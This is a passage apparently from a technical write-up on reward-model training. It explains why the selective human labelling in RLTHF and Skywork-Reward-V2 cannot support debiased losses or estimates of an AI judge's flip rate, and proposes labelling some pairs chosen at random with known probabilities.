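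RLTHF and *Skywork-Reward-V2* only do the former, so this problem doesn't affect their published results. It would affect a trainer who reused their human labels in a debiased loss or to estimate the judge's flip rate. RLTHF picks pairs by a fixed rule that gives most of them no chance of being labelled by a person, and weighting can't correct for their absence. Skywork's annotators followed priorities and skipped unclear pairs, so the selection probabilities are unknown. A trainer who wants both uses can spend part of the human budget on pairs drawn at random from the whole dataset, and record each pair's probability of entering the human sample.
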